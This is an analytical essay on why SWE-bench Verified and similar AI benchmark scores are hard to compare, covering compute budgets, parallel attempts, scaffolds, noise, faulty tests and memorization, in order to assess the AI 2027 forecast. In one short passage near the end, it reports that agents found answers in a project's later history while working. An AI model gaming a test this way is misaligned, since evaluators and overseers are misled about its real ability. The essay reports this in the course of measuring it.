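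This purpose is close to the main concern of *AI 2027*, which is that AI companies will use their own systems to speed up AI research. A company can afford many attempts at an important problem, and it has access to its own scoring model. Its research doesn't depend much on whether outsiders know the cost or can reproduce the result. When success can be measured reliably, such as by how fast a program runs, the company can even keep the best attempt automatically.

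A model's best possible score can be much higher than its score on an ordinary budget. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning benchmark within the leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). The higher score should count towards a forecast of the limit of capability, and the lower score towards a forecast of what people could do on an ordinary budget.

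### Forecasting the cost of replacing labour

A forecast about replacing programmers has to consider cost, and a limit on the total cost isn't quite enough. Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and an employer has 1,000 issues. With one attempt at each, Sonnet 4 would solve 727 for $500. If eight attempts and a selector produced its parallel score, it would solve 802 for $4,000, or $4 per issue. That is well below the $15 an engineer would earn for a 15-minute repair, so the system meets the survey's cost condition.

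But the employer has paid an extra $3,500 to solve 75 more issues, or about $47 for each. At $60 an hour, this is worthwhile only if those issues would have taken an engineer more than 47 minutes each. Otherwise the employer would save money by making one attempt at each issue and giving the failures to an engineer, assuming someone can tell which attempts failed. The additional issues are probably harder than average, so parallel attempts might still save money, but the employer can't determine this from the benchmark score alone.

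A patch that passes the tests may also need more work. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents released between mid-2024 and mid-to-late 2025. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. One revision based on a reviewer's comments may be more useful to an employer than several new attempts made without feedback.

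People can therefore agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will replace workers. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who expects short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think we can infer from benchmark progress about progress towards AI that can do all human work.

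### Forecasting the rate of progress

For measuring a rate, it matters more that the earlier and later scores come from the same method than which method it is. Let s₀ and s₁ be the single-attempt scores of an older and a newer model, and let g₀ and g₁ be the points that parallel attempts add to each. The rise in single-attempt scores is s₁ − s₀. The rise in parallel scores is

(s₁ − s₀) + (g₁ − g₀).

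If parallel attempts help both models by a similar amount, the last term is small and the two methods give nearly the same result. Comparing the older model's single-attempt score with the newer model's parallel score gives (s₁ − s₀) + g₁ instead, which adds the newer model's whole gain from parallel attempts to the apparent progress.

The table applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September.

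| Older score | Newer score | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, 62.3% | Single attempt, 77.2% | 14.9 |
| Parallel, 70.3% | Parallel, 82.0% | 11.7 |
| Single attempt, 62.3% | Parallel, 82.0% | 19.7 |
| Parallel, 70.3% | Single attempt, 77.2% | 6.9 |

The two consistent comparisons differ by 3.2 points, while the two mixed ones differ by 12.8. The 3.2-point difference is largely because a higher score leaves less room to improve. By either consistent method, the newer model's failure rate was between 39% and 40% lower than the older model's. This close agreement is partly luck, since the same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 28% with single attempts and 33% with parallel ones.

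A consistent comparison also requires a similar number of attempts at both dates. If Anthropic made more attempts per issue with Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of the rise in parallel scores came from the extra compute.

In the October discussion, one participant pointed out that scores on a common setup hadn't improved in four months, and asked whether people with short timelines would have predicted that. The post's author replied that the infrastructure around the models should be expected to improve too, and that a superintelligent system was unlikely to run on today's infrastructure. Using a common setup is better for isolating progress in the models, but to measure progress in complete agents, it is better to include improvements in infrastructure.

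*AI 2027*'s forecast is about agents, so there is a good case for using the best setup available at each date. The same rule applies to the starting score, so anyone who measures progress up to Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% should start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3%.

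## How much does the compute budget change a measured score, and how should it be reported?

More compute can raise a model's score by more than ten points or hardly at all, depending on the benchmark. On software repair tasks, most of the benefit of longer runs seems to come within the first ten million or so tokens. After that, the number of answers an agent may give affects the score more than how long it may work. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its compute budget, and a forecast is hard to resolve unless it specifies one.

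### AISI's experiment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run the broadest experiment on how the compute budget affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

The main part covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six used the same simple scaffold on the same tasks from five benchmarks. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so the run could continue beyond the model's context limit.

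Each model made ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each run. After each answer, a prompt instructed the agent to consider whether its approach was right and then refine the answer or try something different. In five of the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other five, the feedback confirmed only that the scaffold had saved the answer. A run also ended early if another language model flagged the agent as repeating itself.

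On most of the benchmarks, the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the agent had no feedback. Their scores are therefore closer to pass@k than to the single-attempt scores in the *AI 2027* dispute. They also didn't test SWE-bench Verified, and the closest benchmark they used was a set of 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

For security, they reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. Each run was limited to 50 million tokens on the puzzles and up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

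### How much did longer runs help?

The table shows how many points the six models gained on average when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the experiment's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
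| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as big as the average gain. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve problems. The software results are steadier, and they suggest that an agent with 16 million tokens for a repair gains little from more.

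AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a much larger gain of about 25% on software tasks. It measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the table starts where the usual range of budgets ends. That range is very wide for SWE-bench Pro, where some evaluators stop an agent after 50 turns and others after 250. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to roughly 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Two evaluators could therefore both follow published practice and still get quite different scores for the same model.

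Security tasks benefit from far larger budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed a budget between 10 million and 50 million tokens. At the 50 million limit, the average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. AISI cautioned that the pattern might not hold for all software engineering tasks, and the later SWE-bench Pro results support this.

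Task length probably explains part of the difference. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security puzzles, AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose with human time raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Roughly, a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. The longest tasks are therefore the first to exceed a fixed budget.

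Few tasks in SWE-bench Verified are long enough for this to matter much. Its annotators expected 91% of the problems to take an experienced engineer an hour or less, so several million tokens should be enough for most of them. A forecast about day-long projects would depend far more on how long the agents could run.

### Do fixed budgets hide more as models improve?

McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores measured at a fixed compute budget increasingly understate what newer models can do. Their evidence is strong for security tasks and much weaker for software repairs.

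To test this, they measured how much each model's success rate rose with every tenfold increase in tokens, counting from the point where it began to solve tasks. They then calculated the correlation between the models' order by this measure and their order by release date, where 1 means the orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.94 for the security puzzles, 0.60 for both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.20 for SWE-bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With six models per benchmark in the main experiment, a correlation of 0.20 is very weak evidence of a relationship.

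Newer models improved in up to three ways on the security puzzles and the five main benchmarks. On all six, they solved more tasks in at least two separate runs. On every benchmark except HealthBench, they also succeeded more consistently at tasks within their reach. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

The budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimated the length of security task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who extrapolated from the same models' results at the smaller budget would therefore expect slower progress.

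The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest budget that still improves performance has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Performance levelled off at some point for models from every release period.

### One long run or ten short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare serial and parallel compute. For a fixed total number of tokens, they compared one run that used them all with ten runs that each used a tenth. A task counted as solved if any run solved it, so the scores were computed without a selector. The table shows the results at each benchmark's largest budget.

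| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten short runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |

Splitting the budget across several runs helped most on the two benchmarks where a model only has to answer a question. On the other three, an agent has to work through many steps, and short runs often end before it has made enough progress. For SWE-bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total reached at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per run. At Sonnet 4's price of $3 per million tokens read, 23 million tokens would cost $69, which is more than an hour of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Discounts for repeated text could make that cost much lower.

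The 2.8 points on SWE-bench Pro are not comparable to the 7.5 points that parallel attempts added to Sonnet 4's score, because Anthropic presumably used more compute in total for its parallel attempts, whereas McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total compute differently.

The benefit of splitting also shrank for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified don't show the same steady decline. Across all 500 issues, parallel attempts added about 6.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 for Sonnet 4 and 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5.

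On SWE-bench Pro, letting an agent reconsider its answer made a bigger difference. Success rose by 14.4 points between the first answer and the best one, and 90% of this gain came within three or four answers. Without feedback, the gain was still 12.7 points. Agents that had found a correct patch generally kept it, so grading only the last answer of these runs didn't lower the score.

This makes "single attempt" less precise than it seems. A developer could build the same prompt into a scaffold, have the agent review its patch three times, and submit only the last version. That would count as one attempt under every definition in the dispute, because one continuous run produces one patch without using the hidden tests. The benefit may be smaller than 12.7 points, though, because an agent that expects another chance may submit its first answer too soon.

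### Why serial and parallel compute behave differently

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) explains these patterns by looking at individual tasks. When an agent makes a single long run, its success rate across a benchmark tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. But the curve for each task is S-shaped, staying near zero until the agent has roughly the number of tokens the task requires and then rising quickly.

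Averaging many of these curves can produce a straight line. Suppose five tasks require about 100,000, 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million tokens. Each time the budget roughly triples, the agent solves one more task and the score rises by 20 points. The line stays straight only while each tripling lets the agent solve another task, and it has to flatten as the score nears 100%. If most tasks need similar numbers of tokens, as they may in SWE-bench Verified, the score rises steeply over a narrow range and then levels off.

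Parallel attempts follow a different curve because each one starts again from nothing. By the formula for pass@k, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success, divided by the number needed for a 10% chance, is

ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 22,

however likely each attempt is to succeed. The curve for a single task is therefore spread over a 22-fold range of compute. Jorgensen and colleagues found that serial runs are different because successful runs at the same task use similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale. An agent with 3 million tokens may be almost certain to finish a task that requires 1 million, while ten runs of 300,000 tokens may all fail.

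On open-ended problems, where a program can score every attempt, the gain from parallel sampling can be calculated exactly. If two contestants draw attempts from the same model and one draws ten times as many as the other, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the contestant with more attempts wins with odds of ten to one. In the Elo rating system from chess, those odds correspond to a gap of 400 points, so independent sampling gains 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* compares agents with this rate. Several exceeded it at small budgets, but all fell below it at the largest ones.

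Long runs may therefore start well and then waste much of their budget. joyemang33 tested current agents on a two-week programming contest from 2022 and found that they stopped improving within 24 hours, while the top human contestants had kept improving throughout. But *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that agents that learned from their earlier work beat repeated sampling with the same total budget. The value of a long run seems to depend on whether earlier work is useful to the agent, and for how long.

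Cost can change the comparison too. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) measures a method by −ln(1 − p)/c, where p is its chance of success and c is its cost. Suppose a long run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while a short one costs 10 cents and succeeds 20% of the time. The long run scores 0.92 and the short one 2.23. For the same dollar, ten short runs would produce at least one success 89% of the time. But on SWE-bench, a user would still have to find a correct patch among the ten.

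### Letting AI systems spend what a person would cost

Joel Becker and a co-author at METR argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that evaluators often stop agents too early. They think evaluators should let an agent use tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would for the same task.

Their main example is METR's RE-Bench. They had expected the models to stop improving as the number of attempts grew, but scores kept rising in a nearly straight line. A single run's score usually levels off, but agents can see their own scores on RE-Bench, so a scaffold can start many short attempts and keep the best.

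They give three more examples of benchmarks where a larger budget might help:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a language model for a given benchmark. Some models stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to do better.
- PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The best of three attempts by people with doctoral-level training scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had four times as long.
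- WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while an agent spends at most a few dollars.

Only RE-Bench has measurements of what the extra spending achieved. For the other three, Becker and his co-author predict that newer models would benefit from it. The PostTrainBench correlation could partly reflect agents that keep going because their work is already succeeding.

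Their argument is weaker for software repairs. SWE-bench Pro scores had almost stopped rising at the top of the usual budget range, so agents with that much compute already meet Becker's first condition. A scaffold also can't automatically keep the best of many patches when hidden tests decide which is best. Becker also suggested METR's study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. Even when a benchmark score understates what a model could do with more compute, it can still overstate how useful the model's patches are.

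Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending per task can rise. AI systems can take on larger tasks, or they can spend more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. SWE-bench Verified has always had the same 500 issues, so any rise in spending per issue there must come from the second.

### Would better reporting have settled the dispute?

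Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, proposes publishing a curve of score against compute instead of a single number, and AISI also recommends curves. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at ICML 2026, Brown argues that single numbers hide trends in both capability and safety. Brown also wants companies to consider realistic high-compute use when they assess whether a model is dangerous.

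For SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues' results for Opus 4.5 give two points on such a curve. The model scored 70.9% with one attempt and 77.6% with about 22 times as many steps, a gain of roughly 5 percentage points per tenfold increase. At the rate of progress in spring 2025, new models added as much in about two months. Anthropic's pairs of scores can't be plotted this way because the company didn't say how much compute it used for either score.

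A curve would have shown exactly what the extra attempts added, but not which point to compare with 85%. A forecaster could instead fix the score and predict the cost of reaching it, one of the measures that METR (2026) describes in a review of ways to report ability. However, that cost can't be measured until some system reaches the score.

METR also warns that the shape of the curve can depend on how long the agent expects to work. An agent that expects to have a week may plan differently from one that expects to have a day, so stopping a long run early may not show what a short run would have achieved. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes one solution, a benchmark that lets the agent check its remaining time and tokens.

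McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing successive models under the same rules and over the same range of compute. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, likewise says that a best-of-k score and a fixed-budget pass@1 score should not be plotted on the same axis. Either rule would have prevented the worst comparisons in the dispute, which measured progress from a single-attempt score to a parallel one.

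The budget should include the compute used to select an answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) allows a method with four times the normal budget to use three parts for generating answers and one part for choosing between them. By this rule, Kim and colleagues' 22-fold figure is too low because it leaves out more than 200 votes per issue.

Two runs that use the same number of tokens can have very different costs. Repeated input accounts for much of the cost of coding agents, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), and companies usually charge less for it than for ordinary input. *Agent in a Bottle* counts an output token as two ordinary input tokens and a repeated input token as a tenth of an ordinary one. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per success. In robot-control tests, *OpenRUA* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet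 5 cost $93.30 per success and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $11.20, although Sonnet 5 had the lower token prices. Sonnet 5 took longer and failed more often.

The easiest change would be to state the budget beside every score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. Of the 20 sources for SWE-bench Pro, only one gave a token limit. If Anthropic had published its number of attempts and total cost, readers could have checked whether its parallel scores met the AI 2025 survey's cost condition, but they still wouldn't have known which kind of score *AI 2027* had forecast.

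Evaluators could also report the cost per task and test every model on a common harness (scaffold). Suppose a model scored 60% with a standard harness and 90% with one that used its developer's own context-management features. The 60% would allow a fairer comparison with other companies' models, but evaluators could reasonably use the 90% to check a forecast about the best available agent. Publishing both with clear labels, as ARC Prize did with o3's scores at two levels of compute, would let readers choose the one that fits their question.

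SWE-bench's maintainers use a stricter version of the common harness for their bash-only leaderboard, where every model works through a command line with the same minimal scaffold. Requiring this scaffold would have excluded Anthropic's parallel scores. It would also have excluded any progress in the software around the model, which a forecast about agents should count. Nor does it guarantee equal spending, since one model may take many more steps than another.

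### A forecasting question that states its terms

A forecaster could have avoided most of the dispute by asking two questions in April 2025 about the highest share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues that an AI agent would solve by 31 August 2025. One question would have covered agents that make a single attempt at each issue, and the other would have covered agents that make several.

| Term | Single-attempt question | Several-attempt question |
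|---|---|---|
| Attempts per issue | One | Up to eight |
| Patches submitted per issue | One | One |
| Selector | None | Any method that doesn't use the hidden tests |
| Average cost limit per issue | $15 | $15, including selection |
| Starting score | 62.3% | 68.8% |

Three more rules would apply to both questions. Customers must be able to use the model by the deadline. Issues the developer leaves out count as failures. The developer must state the number of attempts and the total cost, or someone else must be able to repeat the run and measure them.

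The $15 limit equals an engineer's pay for 15 minutes, which is fairly strict because most of the problems would take an engineer longer. The limit applies to the average cost because costs vary so much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites evidence that two identical runs can differ 30-fold in token use. It also found that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7% on SWE-bench Verified tasks.

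Both starting scores are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, adjusted to cover all 500 issues. The rule about customers excludes o3's 71.7%, because OpenAI hadn't yet released that model. The forecaster would also have had to check whether the public leaderboard's 65.4% came from a single attempt and, if so, use it as the first starting score. The 68.8% would be provisional, since Anthropic hadn't disclosed the cost or the number of attempts.

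The first question would probably have resolved at Opus 4.1's 74.5%, assuming its runs cost less than $15 per issue. The second would have resolved at 80.2% if Anthropic had shown that Sonnet 4's parallel attempts met the limits. Otherwise it would also have resolved at 74.5%, because "up to eight" attempts includes one. All these results are below 85%, but Anthropic would have had a reason to publish how it got the higher score.

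## What else makes SWE-bench Verified scores hard to compare?

In Anthropic's reports, parallel attempts raised a model's score by 4.8 to 8 points. A different scaffold can change a score by more than 20 points, and repeating the same test can change it by several. Even so, no plausible correction would raise the best single-attempt score of August 2025 to 85%. Estimates of the pace of progress are much more sensitive to these differences, because a shift of two or three points in the starting score can nearly double them.

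The sizes in the table are only roughly comparable, since some are worst cases and others are averages.

| Source of difference | Size in points |
|---|---|
| Parallel attempts, in Anthropic's reports | 4.8 to 8.0 |
| Issues left out of the test | at most 3.4 for GPT-5 |
| A different scaffold around the same model | 3.0 to 28.6 |
| Gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs | 2.2 to 6.0 |
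| Issues with faulty tests or descriptions | up to 16.4 |
| Memorized solutions | unknown |
| Maintainers' judgement instead of tests | 24.2 lower |

### Missing issues

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that the known solutions to the 23 issues missing from GPT-5's score did not reliably pass the tests on OpenAI's computers, so a correct patch might have failed too.

Suppose a model attempts all but m of the 500 issues and solves a share s of those it attempts. Its score on all 500 would be s × (1 − m/500) if it failed every missing issue, and m/500 higher if it solved them all.

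| Published score | Missing issues | Full score if it failed them all | Full score if it solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.7% | 11 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5, 74.9% | 23 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Epoch AI's test, 83% | 16 | 80.3% | 83.5% |

The true effect is probably much smaller than these limits allow. Epoch AI notes that at least one run on the SWE-bench maintainers' bash-only leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 issues that Epoch leaves out. Removing all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

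The 23 issues missing from OpenAI's results are not a random sample. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark. But even if GPT-5 had solved them half as often as the rest, its score would have dropped only 1.7 points, to 73.2%.

Epoch AI's score for Opus 4.7 is 4.6 points below Anthropic's 87.6%. Most of that gap must come from chance or from how the two organisations ran the model, since solving all 16 missing issues would have added only half a point to Epoch AI's score.

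### The same model in a different scaffold

The largest differences between scores for a single model come from scaffolds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two scaffolds each. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained with R2E-Gym, scored three points higher with that scaffold than with the minimal one. Using the same scaffold for every model can therefore favour the models that suit it.

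R2E-Gym seems to have made Devstral-2 less reliable without taking away most of its ability. With R2E-Gym and the temperature set to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of issues in single attempts. Given five attempts, it solved about 60% at least once, close to the 63.8% it solved in single attempts with the minimal scaffold.

Brand and Denain found a similar gap for DeepSeek's R1-0528. It scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold. In Epoch AI's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. Anthropic and OpenAI choose set-ups that work for their own models, so their published scores are unlikely to be off by 20 points.

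Brand and Denain also cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 62.3% to 70.2% as an example of what a custom scaffold can do. The higher figure is almost certainly Anthropic's score with parallel test-time compute, which Anthropic reports as 70.3%. It is reasonable to credit the scaffold, because the program that starts several attempts and picks one is part of it.

Epoch AI doesn't say how much its February 2026 upgrade raised scores. It re-ran the most important models, and its main chart now shows only results from the new version. Anyone who compares an Epoch AI score from before the upgrade with a later one may mistake the upgrade's effect for progress in the models.

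Smaller choices also affect scores. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions thoroughly, and found that the same prompt didn't help o3. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that how the computers running the tests are configured can change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models.

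Such differences can affect the forecast. For example, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024 but listed it at 69.1% when it released GPT-5. The later score leaves out 23 issues, and OpenAI may also have changed the scaffold or the model in between.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model and scaffold ten times on all 500 issues, at two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

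Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word. On one Django issue, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

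This variation comes from issues that a model solves only some of the time, which are also the issues where parallel attempts help. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 issues, as in the earlier worked example, the number it solves in one run has a standard deviation of 5, or one percentage point on the benchmark. Chance can raise or lower a score and averages out over many runs, whereas a good selector raises the score every time.

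To detect a true difference of d points between two agents, a tester needs roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36.

We should therefore ignore the 0.2-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and the 0.1-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Averages over several trials are more reliable. If Sonnet 4.5's scores vary as much as those of the models in the study, the average of its ten trials has a standard error of about half a point.

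Scores as high as those at issue in the forecast may vary less between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running and evaluating coding agents, warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not a universal constant. The three models in the study averaged between 16% and 64%, well below the scores in the forecast. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with screenshots, varied by five points over five trials, more than on the other versions.

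### How many issues are faulty?

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of all the issues in the benchmark were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the issues that o3 had trouble with were faulty. Because the second figure covers only part of the benchmark, the two estimates are much closer than the percentages are.

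Brand and Denain found 85 issues that none of five leading systems on the public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, using deliberately strict standards. Applying that proportion to all 85 gave them an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying it also to issues that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%.

OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and audited the 138 issues that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and another team checked any fault they found. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 issues, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate, partly because OpenAI inspected more issues and partly because it found faults in a larger share of them. The true number could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 issues.

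In 49 of the 82, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is a request to make a program read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests check behavior that isn't described in the issue. For example, sympy's developers once fixed three faults in the same function together, but the benchmark describes only one of them and tests all three.

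An agent that solved every issue except those 82 would score 83.6%. It would have to pass at least seven of the faulty issues to reach the 85% that *AI 2027* forecast, and at least 22 to reach the survey's 88%. The forecasters presumably didn't know about these faults, which make both forecasts look more ambitious now than they did at the time.

However, the audit doesn't set a firm ceiling on scores, because an agent can pass a faulty test by guessing what the test requires or by remembering the original solution. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 issues on average and must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

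Epoch AI found that the models it tried had, between them, solved 87% of its 484 issues, but that figure isn't a ceiling on scores either. About 63 issues were left unsolved, some of them faulty and others perhaps just hard. Mythos Preview must have solved at least 32 of these. A score above 87% shows that a model can pass issues that none of Epoch AI's models had solved, but the score alone can't show whether it did so through skill, guesswork or memory.

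### Had the models seen the answers?

Some of the success on SWE-bench Verified probably came from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a Django setting called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly requested in the issue. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

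To look for more evidence, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each issue for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized content. All three reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one issue from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of an issue and its solution from the issue's ID alone.

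This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the models that set the starting scores had probably seen many of them too. Exposure distorts the measured pace of progress only if newer models benefit from it more than older ones did.

Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each patch with the original solution and estimated the probability that the patch was memorized, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every issue where that probability exceeded a threshold for any of the models being compared. The main threshold removed between 8% and 15% of the issues in each of three SWE-bench versions, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench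 Verified had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same with the suspicious issues excluded, so the model would probably still have passed 85%. However, Anthropic was checking its own model, and it acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect.

Agents can also find answers while they work, for example in a project's later history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked access to such answers on another version of SWE-bench and found that scores changed by less than one point to 9.1 points, depending on the model.

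OpenAI recommended that other developers also stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning found fewer and milder signs of memorization. OpenAI later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. It explains that software developers often write tests to check one particular change, which makes the tests too strict for judging other solutions.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

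To study whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the benchmark's tests, METR asked four maintainers from three of its projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what wrote each one. The patches covered 95 issues and came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests.

Maintainers don't always agree on which patches are good enough to merge. When METR showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the issues would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores, a gap about three times the largest gain Anthropic reported from parallel attempts.

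The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so test scores can miss progress as well as overstate usefulness. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks.

METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero.

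### Which differences could change the verdict?

*AI 2027* missed by 10.5 points at its deadline. Chance can't explain a miss that large, because it is seven times the median standard deviation between runs. Missing issues can't explain it either, because Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 on all 500 issues and GPT-5 could have scored at most 76.1% on the full set. Even Sonnet 4's parallel score of 80.2% fell 4.8 points short, which is more than three standard deviations.

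A much better scaffold could in principle have closed the gap, and its score would have counted under the forecast, but nobody published such a score by the deadline.

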